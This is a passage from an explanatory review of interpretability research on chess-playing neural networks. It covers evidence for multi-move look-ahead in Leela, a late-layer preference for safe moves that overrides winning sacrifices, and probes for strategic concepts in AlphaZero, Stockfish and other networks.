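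Future moves could also be readable because the network has already chosen its first move and the rest follows from it. Razlighi and colleagues found signs of this in a video version of their model, which also draws the opponent's reply. When the model's first move was right, the reply it drew was the best one 51.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% when that move was wrong. After a wrong first move, the drawn reply tended to be one that made the mistake appear to work, so the continuation did little to test the move. Learning to draw continuations still helped. A video model trained on whole lines found the correct first move in 41.7% of test puzzles, against 33.7% for one trained on first moves alone.

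The patching and ablation experiments, rather than the probe, are the main evidence that the future move influences Leela's choice.

### How many turns ahead?

T82 looks ahead beyond half-move 3. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to half-moves 5 and 7, using the same network and puzzles, plus 2,200 more puzzles with lines of exactly seven half-moves. The paper's summary describes the result as information about the board "up to seven moves ahead", but these are half-moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth turn, counting the present one.

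| Half-move | The player's turn | A mate on this turn is a | Evidence in T82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | mate in one | the network's output |
| 3 | second | mate in two | large patching effects and an accurate probe |
| 5 | third | mate in three | clear effects in some types of puzzle, weak in others |
| 7 | fourth | mate in four | small patching effects, and a probe only slightly better than on a random network |

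Half-move 5 is also the average depth to which the masters in Gobet's experiment calculated, although a line that a player describes aloud is hardly the same as a trace in a network's activations. In Reshevsky's minority attack, the push to b5 came at half-move 27.

The fading may be related to the fixed number of layers. T82 has to fit all its computation into 15 layers, while a person can repeat the same mental step as often as necessary. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues pointed out that a similar chess transformer stopped improving after about eight layers. The commenter took this as a sign that such networks have trouble learning deeper look-ahead, since each layer has its own weights and can't reuse what another has learned.

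Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that the effect of a future move depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The effect is strongest when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It is weaker when all the moves land on different squares, and weakest when the player captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Perhaps a recapture is so obvious that the network doesn't need to store much about it.

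This ordering holds at half-moves 3 and 5, and roughly at half-move 7. Head L12H12 follows it too. In some longer puzzles with two exchanges in a row, it carries information directly from the square of half-move 5 to the square of half-move 1. So the network seems to have a mechanism that responds to a certain pattern of captures, whether the pattern occurs now or a turn later. Cruz derived the rule from the results it describes, and a couple of puzzle types don't fit, so it needs a test on new positions. But reuse of the same mechanism at different distances would be important, because simply memorising tactics would be less likely to produce it.

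L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in longer lines that win something else. The probes could also decode the opponent's moves, which had little effect in the patching experiments. Oddly, the opponent's half-move 4 was harder to decode than the player's own half-move 5.

### Tracing features in a newer network

Squares and heads are rather coarse units. Patching can show that h4 is important, but not which of the many things stored there made the difference. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the computation into smaller parts, this time in BT4. They trained a simplified stand-in for each attention layer and each feed-forward network. Each stand-in has 16,384 components, called features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. Many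 features have a recognisable meaning, such as "enemy knight here" or "square that my bishop can reach". To find out which features matter for a move, they removed them one at a time and recorded the change in the move's probability and in later features. They call the resulting diagram of influences a reasoning pathway.

One of their examples is a mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice on g6 and ends with a rook on h4. The pathway for the knight's move contains features for the defence of g6 by Black's h-pawn, a cluster of features for a rook attack from h4, and a later attention feature that passes this information back to g6. A different method on a newer network therefore leads to the same account that Jenner and colleagues pieced together from T82, with more detail about what information the network stores at the squares.

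The longest case study in the paper is less flattering to the network. White can give mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, under the protection of a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Since the mate takes a single half-move, the example can't show look-ahead over several turns, but it does show what the choice depends on:

- Three features carry the news that the bishop covers h7. Cutting their links from d3 to h7 lowers the queen move from 28.8% to 23.4%, and subtracting twice their normal contribution lowers it to 0.7%.
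- A feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends. Copying it onto h7, as if Black's rook defended the pawn, lowers the queen move to 9.3%.
- Removing White's own pawn on g2 raises the queen move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing the feature that detects it has nearly the same effect, at 90.6%.

The bishop and the rook should matter because they decide whether the queen's capture is mate, but the pawn on g2 should not, since the capture ends the game with or without it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence in this position. The case also suggests that the network either did not work out the position after the capture, or did but gave more weight to something else. Such errors are unusual for BT4, which solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

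Another of their examples comes closer to strategy. In a complicated middlegame, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. According to Lin and colleagues, the pathway for this move includes features for opening a file for White's rook, a possible queen check on f7, developing a bishop to g2 and a likely reply by Black's queen. An annotator might give similar reasons for the move. But people chose the labels for these features, and the features may not add up to an aim, because an open file and a well-placed bishop could each add to the move's score without the network representing any order in which White should use them.

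### One line or several?

All the T82 experiments on half-move 3 followed a single line of play. That is enough to show look-ahead but not search, which means comparing several lines. Jenner and colleagues explain that a network could examine one promising line and, if it failed, fall back on a safe move without examining anything else.

Cruz looked for positions with two lines that T82 rated about equally. Both first moves had to have a probability of at least 30%, the replies and follow-ups had to be clear, neither line could end in mate, and the important squares all had to be different. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these conditions. Patching the square of half-move 3 in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. L12H12 seemed to handle the two lines separately, carrying information from each follow-up to the first move of the same line.

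This is good evidence that T82 can represent two lines at once, but weaker evidence about how it compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers one candidate's probability raises the other's, even if the network worked out the two lines separately. The comparison might happen only in the final softmax.

The pathways in BT4 support the same conclusion. For pairs of rival moves, Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features of each and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. The average overlap was 7%, or about 13 shared features out of each hundred. It fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Two random sets of features would overlap by only 0.17%, so rival moves do share some computation. Part of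 the separation probably follows from the architecture, since the policy head scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends.

A small unpublished test gives more direct evidence about how the network combines lines of play. Jenner told Filan about a few positions that he and his colleagues had set up with two ways of starting a mating attack. The network still evaluated the position as winning when they interfered with one attack, but interfering with both lowered the evaluation by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This would be expected if the network represents either attack as enough to win. It can't be a by-product of probabilities adding up to one, because the two attacks don't compete for a share of the evaluation. The researchers never found a way to run the test on a large number of puzzles.

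### Calculation or pattern recognition?

The main objection to this evidence is that a network could produce the same results by recognising patterns that span several moves. A reader raised it in the comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, using the knight sacrifice as an example. The network may first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training it learns the exceptions. The sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Eventually the network has a detailed rule for when the sacrifice works, without ever playing through the moves.

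Such a rule has to take account of h4, because the rook needs that square. Patching h4 or cutting the link from h4 to g6 would therefore spoil the choice of the knight's move, and a probe could learn to read h4 from the information the rule uses. The critic concluded that these methods can't separate the two explanations even in principle, since both require that information to be in the network and disagree about how it got there.

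The objection is strong against any one of these results, but weaker against the finding that the same parts turn up in so many positions. Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two explanations. A network might learn the rule for g6 and h4 only, or for the mirror image as well, or for any capture on g6 when the h-pawn can't safely recapture, and so on up to a completely general procedure. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as his best evidence because they do the same job across a broad range of positions. The critic answered that general parts are not enough. A network may have a circuit that computes where a bishop can go, but if no bishop ever blocked this particular mate in training, it won't use that circuit to choose the knight's move, whereas a network that calculated would detect the block the first time it came up.

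The later findings are mixed. L12H12's reuse at half-move 5 is easier to explain if the network has a general way of connecting later moves with earlier ones. The strong dependence on the type of capture and on whether the line ends in mate fits better with a collection of learned patterns, as does BT4's sensitivity to the pawn on g2. Cruz does not claim to have settled whether T82 plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way.

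Cruz ran one informal test on unfamiliar positions. None of the four million Lichess puzzles offered a choice between two different sacrifices that each forced mate on the next turn, so Cruz composed some. T82 sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. In one position where it missed both, L12H12's strongest links still connected the right squares, though only weakly. The mechanism apparently carried over to new positions but was too weak to decide the move. A missed mate is also poor evidence that the network never found it, since later layers can override a solution that earlier ones reached.

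Another test is whether accuracy falls as the solution gets longer, since a person who calculates finds long mates harder than short ones. The critic tested the network on about 1,900 composed problems that had only one winning move, and found that it picked the right first move more often in the longer mates. There was also little sign that the value head had detected the mates. It gave White roughly a 40% chance of winning when the policy head found the first move and 30% when it didn't. Jenner suspected that many of these problems were too hard for the network, and that it often got the first move right because the move was a natural one. His own study had removed such cases by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve. He also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

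On ordinary puzzles, accuracy does fall as the solution gets longer. Lin and colleagues report that BT4 solves 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five. Calculation could explain this decline, but so could pattern recognition, because longer patterns are rarer and harder to learn. Razlighi and colleagues tested the image model by measuring how deep the chess engine Stockfish had to search before it preferred the right move. The model found 68% of the moves that Stockfish preferred at depth 1 and 48% of those that needed depth 2 or 3. Accuracy then levelled off at around 40%, even for moves that needed a depth of 10 or more. A program that calculated only a few half-moves ahead should instead keep getting worse as the required depth grows.

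Memorisation is easier to exclude. Razlighi and colleagues removed or shifted a single piece in their test puzzles. When the original move was still best, the image model chose it 82% of the time. When another move had become best, the model chose the old move 35% of the time and the new one 40% of the time. Copying the move from the most similar training position found the new move in 7% of cases. But a rule with many exceptions would also be sensitive to a single piece, so this test doesn't distinguish calculation from the kind of pattern the critic had in mind.

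A more telling experiment would change the network's representation of a future move and see whether its first move changes to match. Suppose a position offers one mate that starts with a knight move and another that starts with a rook move. A researcher could try replacing the representation of the first mate with that of the second. If the network then switched to the rook move, and this worked across many unrelated tactics, the result would be hard to explain by separate rules. Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues had no results of this kind. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often ruined the network's play, but so did random changes of a similar size.

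The critic proposed a different experiment, which requires training a new network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The researchers would remove one tactical motif from the examples for mate prediction but keep it in the examples for choosing moves. A network that calculates could still predict those mates by following the moves it has learned to choose and checking where they lead, while one that relies on patterns could not, because its training would never have paired that motif with the answer "mate". Jenner expected that removing a narrow motif would make little difference, because both predictions would draw on the same layers. He was much less sure about a broad one, such as every mate by a rook or queen along the king's own back row, so removing a whole family of mates would be more informative.

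## What happens when look-ahead and caution disagree?

Leela's network may miss a winning sacrifice because it never finds the move, or because it finds the move in one layer and drops it in a later one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that middle layers of T82 sometimes favour the right move in puzzles that the full network gets wrong. The autumn 2026 revision, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, traces many of these failures to a preference for safe moves that grows in the last layers. King safety and enemy threats are long-range factors that chess players discuss as strategy, so this preference could be mistaken for a plan.

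### Reading a move from every layer

Normally the policy head receives only the last layer's activations. The logit lens, a method first used on language models, applies the output head to an earlier layer's activations as though the network ended there. This can work because each layer adds to the existing activations instead of replacing them, so their format stays roughly the same. T82 also rescales the activations after every addition. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. This gives a full set of move probabilities for the input and for each of the 15 layers. They number the layers from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

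*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible readings on some language models, and that the same feature may take a different form in different layers. The paper's remedy is to train a small translator for each layer. But these translators learn to reproduce the final output, so they would tend to hide any disagreement between a middle layer and the output that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study.

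A better reason to trust the lens on T82 is that the moves it reads out produce stronger chess with each layer. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by having each layer play its top move in a tournament with 400 games per pairing.

| Moves read from | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Complete network | 2268 |

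The rating hardly rises between layers 5 and 11, then gains 1,151 points in the last three layers. The jump begins in the layer that contains L12H12, the head that carries information from the square of half-move 3 to the square of half-move 1.

The top move can change several times across layers in a single position. In one puzzle that T82 solves, a mirror image of the knight sacrifice on g6, Black gives up a knight on g3 and mates with a rook on h6. The knight move leads at layer 6 with 26.7%, but at layers 9 and 10 it falls behind a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12 the top move, with 51.7%, is the rook's move to h6, which is the mating move played a turn too early. The knight move then recovers to 49.2% at layer 13 and 87.5% in the output. The rook's brief lead may be a trace of look-ahead, if the policy head turns a strong signal on h6 into a move for the current turn. It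 may also have a simpler cause, since a rook on h6 attacks along the king's file.

### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the network ranks the correct first move highest at some earlier layer but not in the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done, and also required T82 to give a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves in the winning line, so the network can finish the combination once the first move has been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

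In one example, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The capture's probability is 88.3% at layer 12, 30.6% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the output. The network's top move is instead to retreat the queen to c8, which loses. In another puzzle, the probability of a rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12.1%, but the two rook moves that overtake it keep the game about level. Some cases are very close. In one, a pawn move beats a queen sacrifice by 36.1% to 36.0%.

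The right move can lead early without the network having solved the puzzle, because the early layers seem to favour captures and some captures happen to be right. The capture on f1 already has 45.7% after layer 0, when the network can hardly have worked out a mate, and three other queen captures share nearly all the rest. The change at layer 12 looks more like a solution, because the capture on f1 gains while its closest rival, a queen capture on h2, drops from 23.3% to 3.3%. Across the whole collection, the right move still leads at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the puzzles.

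The look-ahead tests are therefore important, and they give much the same results on forgotten puzzles as on solved ones:

- Patching the square of half-move 3 (together with the squares of the player's later moves) has an unusually large average effect. Taking the square of half-move 3 alone, the effect exceeds 95% of those from random squares in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that suited the test.
- Zeroing the single link in L12H12 from that square to the square of half-move 1 does more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together in 61.6% of the puzzles.
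- A probe finds the move at half-move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these may simply be harder to read.

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the solution at layer 13 depended on look-ahead. In the 2,068 puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still led at layer 13, they cut the one link in L12H12. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of them, against 5.8% when they cut the strongest other link in the same head. Also cutting the corresponding link in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. So look-ahead helped put the right move first in a substantial share of forgotten puzzles, and the final layer then displaced it. For the rest, the evidence that the network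 had calculated the solution is weaker.

### Measuring a preference for safety

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which properties of a position each layer's moves tend to improve. They took the properties from the handwritten formula in Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. Its king-safety term, for instance, depends on the enemy pieces attacking squares near the king and on the pawns that shelter it. For a concept c and a move m that leads from position s to position s′, the change is

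Δc(m) = c(s′) − c(s)

Both values are from the point of view of the player making the move. The concept preference of layer ℓ is the average change, weighted by the probability π that the layer gives each legal move:

Δc(ℓ) = sum over all legal moves of π(m) · Δc(m)

Suppose a position has only three legal moves, with the following made-up effects on the player's own king safety, in hundredths of a pawn.

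| Move | Change in own king safety | Probability at a middle layer | Probability in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifice | −20 | 60% | 20% |
| Rook move | 0 | 30% | 20% |
| King move | +30 | 10% | 60% |

The middle layer's preference is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = −9, and the output's preference is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +14. Between the middle layer and the output, the network has shifted from moves that expose its king to moves that protect it.

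Sandmann and colleagues calculated these averages for 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, so the results describe ordinary play, not just puzzles. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. In the late layers, these preferences weaken, while preferences for protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats grow. The measure uses only move probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the activations represent king safety. Probes for that concept in AlphaZero were designed to detect such a representation.

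### Steering away from caution

A shift towards safety in the same layers that lose the solutions could be a coincidence. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activations after a given layer would alter the complete network's preference for a concept. Averaging the answer over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares gave one direction v for each concept and layer. They then added a multiple of it to every square:

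new activations = old activations + α · (average length of the activations) · v

The best setting was α = −0.5 at layer 13, which weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats by a change half as long as a typical set of activations. On 10,000 general puzzles, steering with this concept at layer 13 raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with the strength chosen on one half of the puzzles and scored on the other. With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed without steering, and failed 129 that it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, a separate collection that was not used to choose the setting, while steering in random directions had much less effect.

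However, the solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so a general push towards such moves would recover many of them even if safety had nothing to do with why the network forgot them. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles whose solution was not the network's top move at any layer, so it does more than recover solutions the network had found and dropped.

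Sandmann and colleagues tested this alternative by measuring how well each of 31 concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. Concepts that separate these kinds of moves better also tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts (the two about threats and the one about the enemy king) work clearly better than this relation predicts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, works only slightly better. Caution about threats therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though some of the 71.7% probably comes from making forcing moves more attractive.

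Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. This suggests that steering at layer 2 mostly weakened the late override and did little to help the network find the solution.

### Does the training target favour caution?

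T82's training would have favored the sacrifice in the forgotten puzzles, had these positions come up in training. T82 learned to imitate a search, and Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used to produce T82's training data. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the solution, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. T82's preference for the quiet moves therefore differs from the search it was trained to imitate.

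The final layer helps on the 23,601 comparison puzzles that T82 solves, raising the solution's median probability from 46.9% to 79.5%. Measured by the network's training loss, layer 13 is closer to the search result than the output is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. Avoiding risk can reduce the average error over millions of ordinary positions and still lead to the wrong move when a sacrifice wins by force.

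The search finds the sacrifice because the value head's estimate of the player's chance of winning rises sharply once the move has been played, from an average of 21.6% to 75.6%. The low first estimate is consistent with the moves T82 would play. Weighting the value after each legal move by the move's probability gives 23.0%, and more than half of that comes from the solution, despite its small probability. This may also help explain why the value head showed so little sign of detecting the composed mates in the critic's test, since it learned to predict results under the network's usual kind of play, in which the player often misses such mates.

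In a real game, search corrects most of these mistakes. Leela plays the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searches 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. If the search takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead, Leela solves 75.3% with 8 positions.

### A standing preference and a plan

The results show that T82's move can be decided by something other than a calculated line. A concern for safety lowers the probability of a sacrifice even when the network contains the information that the sacrifice works. Strategic judgement can work the same way, as when a player rejects a promising combination because it exposes the king.

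But a program can have a preference without aiming for a particular position. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses a remark that the philosopher Daniel Dennett heard about a chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Nothing in the program stated such a goal, and Cummins shows how the habit could arise without one. A program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, few early moves will score well, and the queen will keep coming out too soon. Cummins distinguishes a rule that a system represents, and can reason about, from one that it merely carries out.

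T82's caution could be of the second kind. The steering direction doesn't settle this, because Sandmann and colleagues calculated it from the network's choice of moves. They could have calculated such a direction for almost any tendency in those choices, whether or not the network represents the concept behind it.

Even a preference that the network represents would be closer to a desire than to a plan. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* distinguishes desires from intentions. Like a desire, the preference applies in every position and competes with other considerations, but it doesn't settle what to do on the next turn.

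In the minority attack, a plan and a dislike of enemy threats could produce some of the same moves. A player with only that dislike might have left the pawn on c6 alone for as long as Byrne did, but the dislike would not explain why Byrne had pushed the b-pawn. A plan has to involve something specific to the position, such as the black pawn that will become weak. The steering direction is an average over 10,000 unrelated positions, so any aims specific to one of them would largely cancel out.

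A preference that lasts all game would not be good evidence either. The network uses the same weights on every turn, so a standing preference automatically persists even when the position changes.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the late layers produce the caution, and that Stockfish's concepts are only stand-ins for whatever the network uses. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran their causal tests only on T82. For long-range plans, the most serious limit is that the concept measure covers only one half-move. Reshevsky's knight needed three moves to get from d2 to e2. The measure would score each move by its immediate effect on king safety, threats or pawn structure, and would not capture why the knight was heading to e2.

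## What do chess networks know about long-range factors?

A player has to recognise a weak pawn to attempt a minority attack, and a network would have to do the same to plan one. Researchers have used probes for more than 200 chess concepts to look for such knowledge.

Many of the definitions come from the handwritten evaluation formula in Stockfish 8. Stockfish relied on such a formula until 2020, when version 12 made a neural network its main evaluation, as Sandmann and colleagues note. The old formula is still a convenient source of definitions because each of its terms assigns a single number to a position.

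| Concept | What the formula counts | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn structure | isolated, doubled, backward and blocked pawns | strategic |
| Space | safe squares for knights and bishops in the centre of the player's own half | strategic |
| King safety | the king's pawn shelter, enemy pieces attacking the squares around it | partly strategic |
| Mobility | squares that the pieces attack | partly strategic |
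| Threats | undefended pieces, pawn advances that would attack a bigger piece | tactical |

The last column depends on how long each factor tends to persist. A backward pawn or a king's broken shelter may remain for the rest of the game, but an attacking queen can arrive or leave in one move.

### Reading the concepts from the activations

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for these concepts in a network with 20 convolutional layers. For each concept, a probe learned to predict its value from the 16,384 activations after a given layer, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. The probe could only add up activations with different weights, and a penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, so it had little power to work out a concept by itself. The researchers scored the numerical concepts on 30,000 other positions with

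r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A probe that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, accuracy is rescaled similarly, so that 50% counts as 0 and 90% as 0.8.

They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training, which supplies the two baselines a probe needs, the raw input (layer 0) and a network with random weights (training step 0). For many concepts, the scores are low at both baselines and stay low until about step 32,000 of a million. After that, they rise through the first ten layers and then level off. The full-length version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score at layer 10. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it must have learned something close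 to this human formula through self-play.

The weak results are mostly about pawns, which is a problem for the minority attack because it is a plan carried out with pawns. McGrath and colleagues could barely read off how many of a player's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. Chess players regard such pawns as a lasting handicap because they get in the bishop's way. A few concepts scored close to zero in every layer. The researchers suspect that the probe is at fault, since there are more pawns than other pieces and a probe with few non-zero weights can't cover them all. It is also possible that AlphaZero doesn't need to count such pawns.

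A probe for isolated pawns would pick out White's target in one version of the minority attack and the wrong pawn in the other. McGrath and colleagues call a pawn isolated if its side has no pawn on either neighbouring file. In Reshevsky's game, the target on d5 was isolated. After the usual trade on c6, the target is Black's pawn on c6, which isn't isolated because Black has a pawn on d5. The harmless-looking pawn on a7 is isolated instead. Stockfish's broader pawn score includes backward pawns such as the one on c6, but it mixes them with everything else about the pawns.

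Results are rather different for Stockfish's newer network, which is much shallower than AlphaZero's and only scores positions, while a separate search chooses the moves. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Aðalsteinn Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson probed the network at the input and after the first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read after that layer, but the size of the gain varied widely. The probe's score for "winnable", a term that marks down endgames known to be hard to win, rose more than fourfold, while its score for space hardly moved. Pálsson and Björnsson did not compare the network with an untrained one, and random weights can also make some facts easier for a simple probe to find, so small gains are weak evidence of learning.

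### Readable concepts and important ones

To see which concepts matter to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues predicted the output of its value head from six Stockfish terms:

predicted value = tanh(w₁ · c₁ + … + w₆ · c₆ + b)

Here each c is one term's score, each w is its fitted weight, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Material was the main predictor early in training. King safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about step 32,000. The results for space differ between the two versions of the study. In the earlier version, space emerges late with a low weight, while in the later version it is among the first two terms to have any detectable effect.

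Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, reached a similar view of king safety by reviewing games between successive versions of AlphaZero. The version at step 32,000 sometimes underestimated the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the version at step 64,000. Giving up a piece for an attack that may take many moves to succeed looks a lot like strategy, but these games were played with search, so the play can't be attributed to the network alone.

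Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much each term helps explain the evaluations of Stockfish's network and those of the old formula. The contributions below are shares of r², averaged over all combinations of the terms.

| Concept | Stockfish's network | Handwritten formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
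| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Pawn structure | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The ranking of the terms is more reliable than the sizes of their contributions. Pálsson and Björnsson report that all the terms together explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations, but the full list of contributions adds up to about 0.75, when the two figures should agree.

Pawn structure could matter to the network even though it explains almost none of the network's evaluation. It explains almost none of the handwritten formula's evaluation either, and that formula contains an explicit term for it. In a mixed sample of positions, an extra rook outweighs everything else, while weak pawns decide games in which material is level. King safety scores low for a different reason. When the two evaluations disagreed about who was clearly better, the formula often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen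 near the king, and the network's evaluation of the attack was more realistic. The network seems to represent king safety in a way that no term in Stockfish 8's formula captures.

A year later, Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested whether probe accuracy indicates how important a concept is. They trained versions of Stockfish's network on data from which they had removed every position with a given concept, such as one side having the only pair of bishops. They then had the versions play each other to measure how much weaker the missing positions had made them. As a check, they included a concept that should be useless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. They found the accuracy of simple linear probes a somewhat unreliable guide to importance. Pálsson (2024), in *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a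 thesis that includes this work, calls accuracy and importance "only moderately correlated".

### Strategic themes in unfamiliar positions

Stockfish's terms are numbers, but players usually think in themes, such as advancing the pawns on one side or settling a knight on a square where no pawn can chase it away. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed for six such strategic themes in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used a collection of positions that experts had labelled by theme, and added 240 newly labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings don't help.

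| Theme | Standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

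These figures are for the most accurate of three kinds of probe. Each probe was trained on equal numbers of positions with and without the theme, so guessing should be about 50% accurate.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an understanding of the themes. The table does not fully support this conclusion. The probe's accuracy is 4 to 11 points lower on Chess960, but a probe can learn shortcuts from standard positions even if the network's own representation is general. The Chess960 collection also has only 40 positions per theme, which is very few to train on.

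More importantly, the study reports no baseline from the raw input or from an untrained network. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, closest to the input, and by layer 15 of 18 it was typically between 50% and 65%. Without a baseline, the high early accuracy could come largely from information already present in the board position. The first row, which comes nearest to the minority attack, has a further problem. Its most accurate probe read the activations for the move that the network had chosen, so if that move was a push of the b-pawn, the probe needed only to recognise the move.

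The decline in later layers probably isn't due only to the "alien" thinking that Lomasov and colleagues describe. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar drop for material and threats in AlphaZero, and suggested that later layers either use such information and discard it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. If a weak pawn on c6 has already increased the network's preference for moving a rook to the c-file, the last layers may use only that preference.

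### Features without a dictionary

In *Chessformer*, Monroe and colleagues studied two middle layers of Maia-3, their network for predicting human moves. They broke the layers' activations into features, much as Lin and colleagues did for BT4. To avoid cherry-picking, they labelled the first 20 features from each layer, since the features are in arbitrary order.

Many of the labels are tactical, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. A few are clearly strategic:

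- a square such as b3 or f6 that has lost the support of a pawn
- a blockading square in front of an enemy pawn
- the player's own vulnerable king in the corner
- a good queenside square for a knight in Queen's Gambit structures

The knight feature is striking because the Carlsbad structure belongs to that family, and knowing where a knight belongs could be part of a plan. But the feature may only mark a good move for the current turn. The researchers labelled the features from the positions that activated them most. They did not test how the features affect the choice of move, and they call the findings preliminary. Maia-3 also learned from people, who make plans, so it may contain strategic features that a network trained on self-play lacks.

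### Long-range ideas in play

The behaviour of strong networks is more impressive than the probing results. Monroe and Chalmers describe three positions they gave to a 243-million-parameter network running without search.

One example involves a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down however long it tries. Leela built one in a lost position against Stockfish and drew. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still put itself 7 points ahead, when a lead of 3 normally means more than a 99% chance of winning. Its assessment stayed above 3 for over 100 moves. The network gave 92.8% to the only move that draws, king to g7, and estimated a 76.3% chance of a draw.

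In another position, Black can push a pawn to b4 and trap a white rook on b3, because a white pawn on b2 blocks its retreat. The push was the network's top choice, at 37%. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the pawn from b2, the rook could escape, and the push fell to 4.76%. Black's estimated chance of winning also fell, from 40.3% to 17.1%, even though White was now a pawn down. The network evidently doesn't favor the push regardless of whether the rook can escape.

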